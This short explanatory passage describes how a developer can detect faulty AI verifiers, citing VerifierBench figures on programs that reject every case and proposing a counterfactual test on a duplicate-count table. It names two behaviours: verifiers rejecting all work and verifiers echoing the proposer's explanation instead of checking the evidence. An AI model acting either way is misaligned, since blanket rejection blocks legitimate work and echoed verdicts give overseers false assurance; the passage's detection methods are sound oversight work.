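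A developer can detect a verifier that objects to everything by measuring its false-alarm rate on findings known to be right. An average over many tasks can hide such a verifier. *VerifierBench* (2026) tests programs that models write to check agents' work, and some of these programs rejected every case they received. Programs that did so accounted for 88% to 96% of each model's false rejections, and they made up about a third of the 222 programs in one batch. Calculating the rate separately for each task is therefore useful for finding these verifiers, and replacing them will help more than making every verifier more lenient.

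A verifier may also repeat the proposer's wording instead of checking the work. The developer can count phrases in the verdict that appear in the proposer's explanation but not in the artifact or the evidence. In a fresh session, some overlap could mean that the explanation leaked through a summary or a project file, or just that the same model tends to phrase things the same way.

Changing only the explanation is a more direct test. The developer keeps the table and the count of 312 duplicates the same but gives the verifier two versions of the explanation. In one, the assistant matched rows by patient number, and in the other, by patient number and admission date. The table shows that the count is wrong in both cases. If the verifier rejects the first version and approves the second, it is judging the explanation instead of the table.
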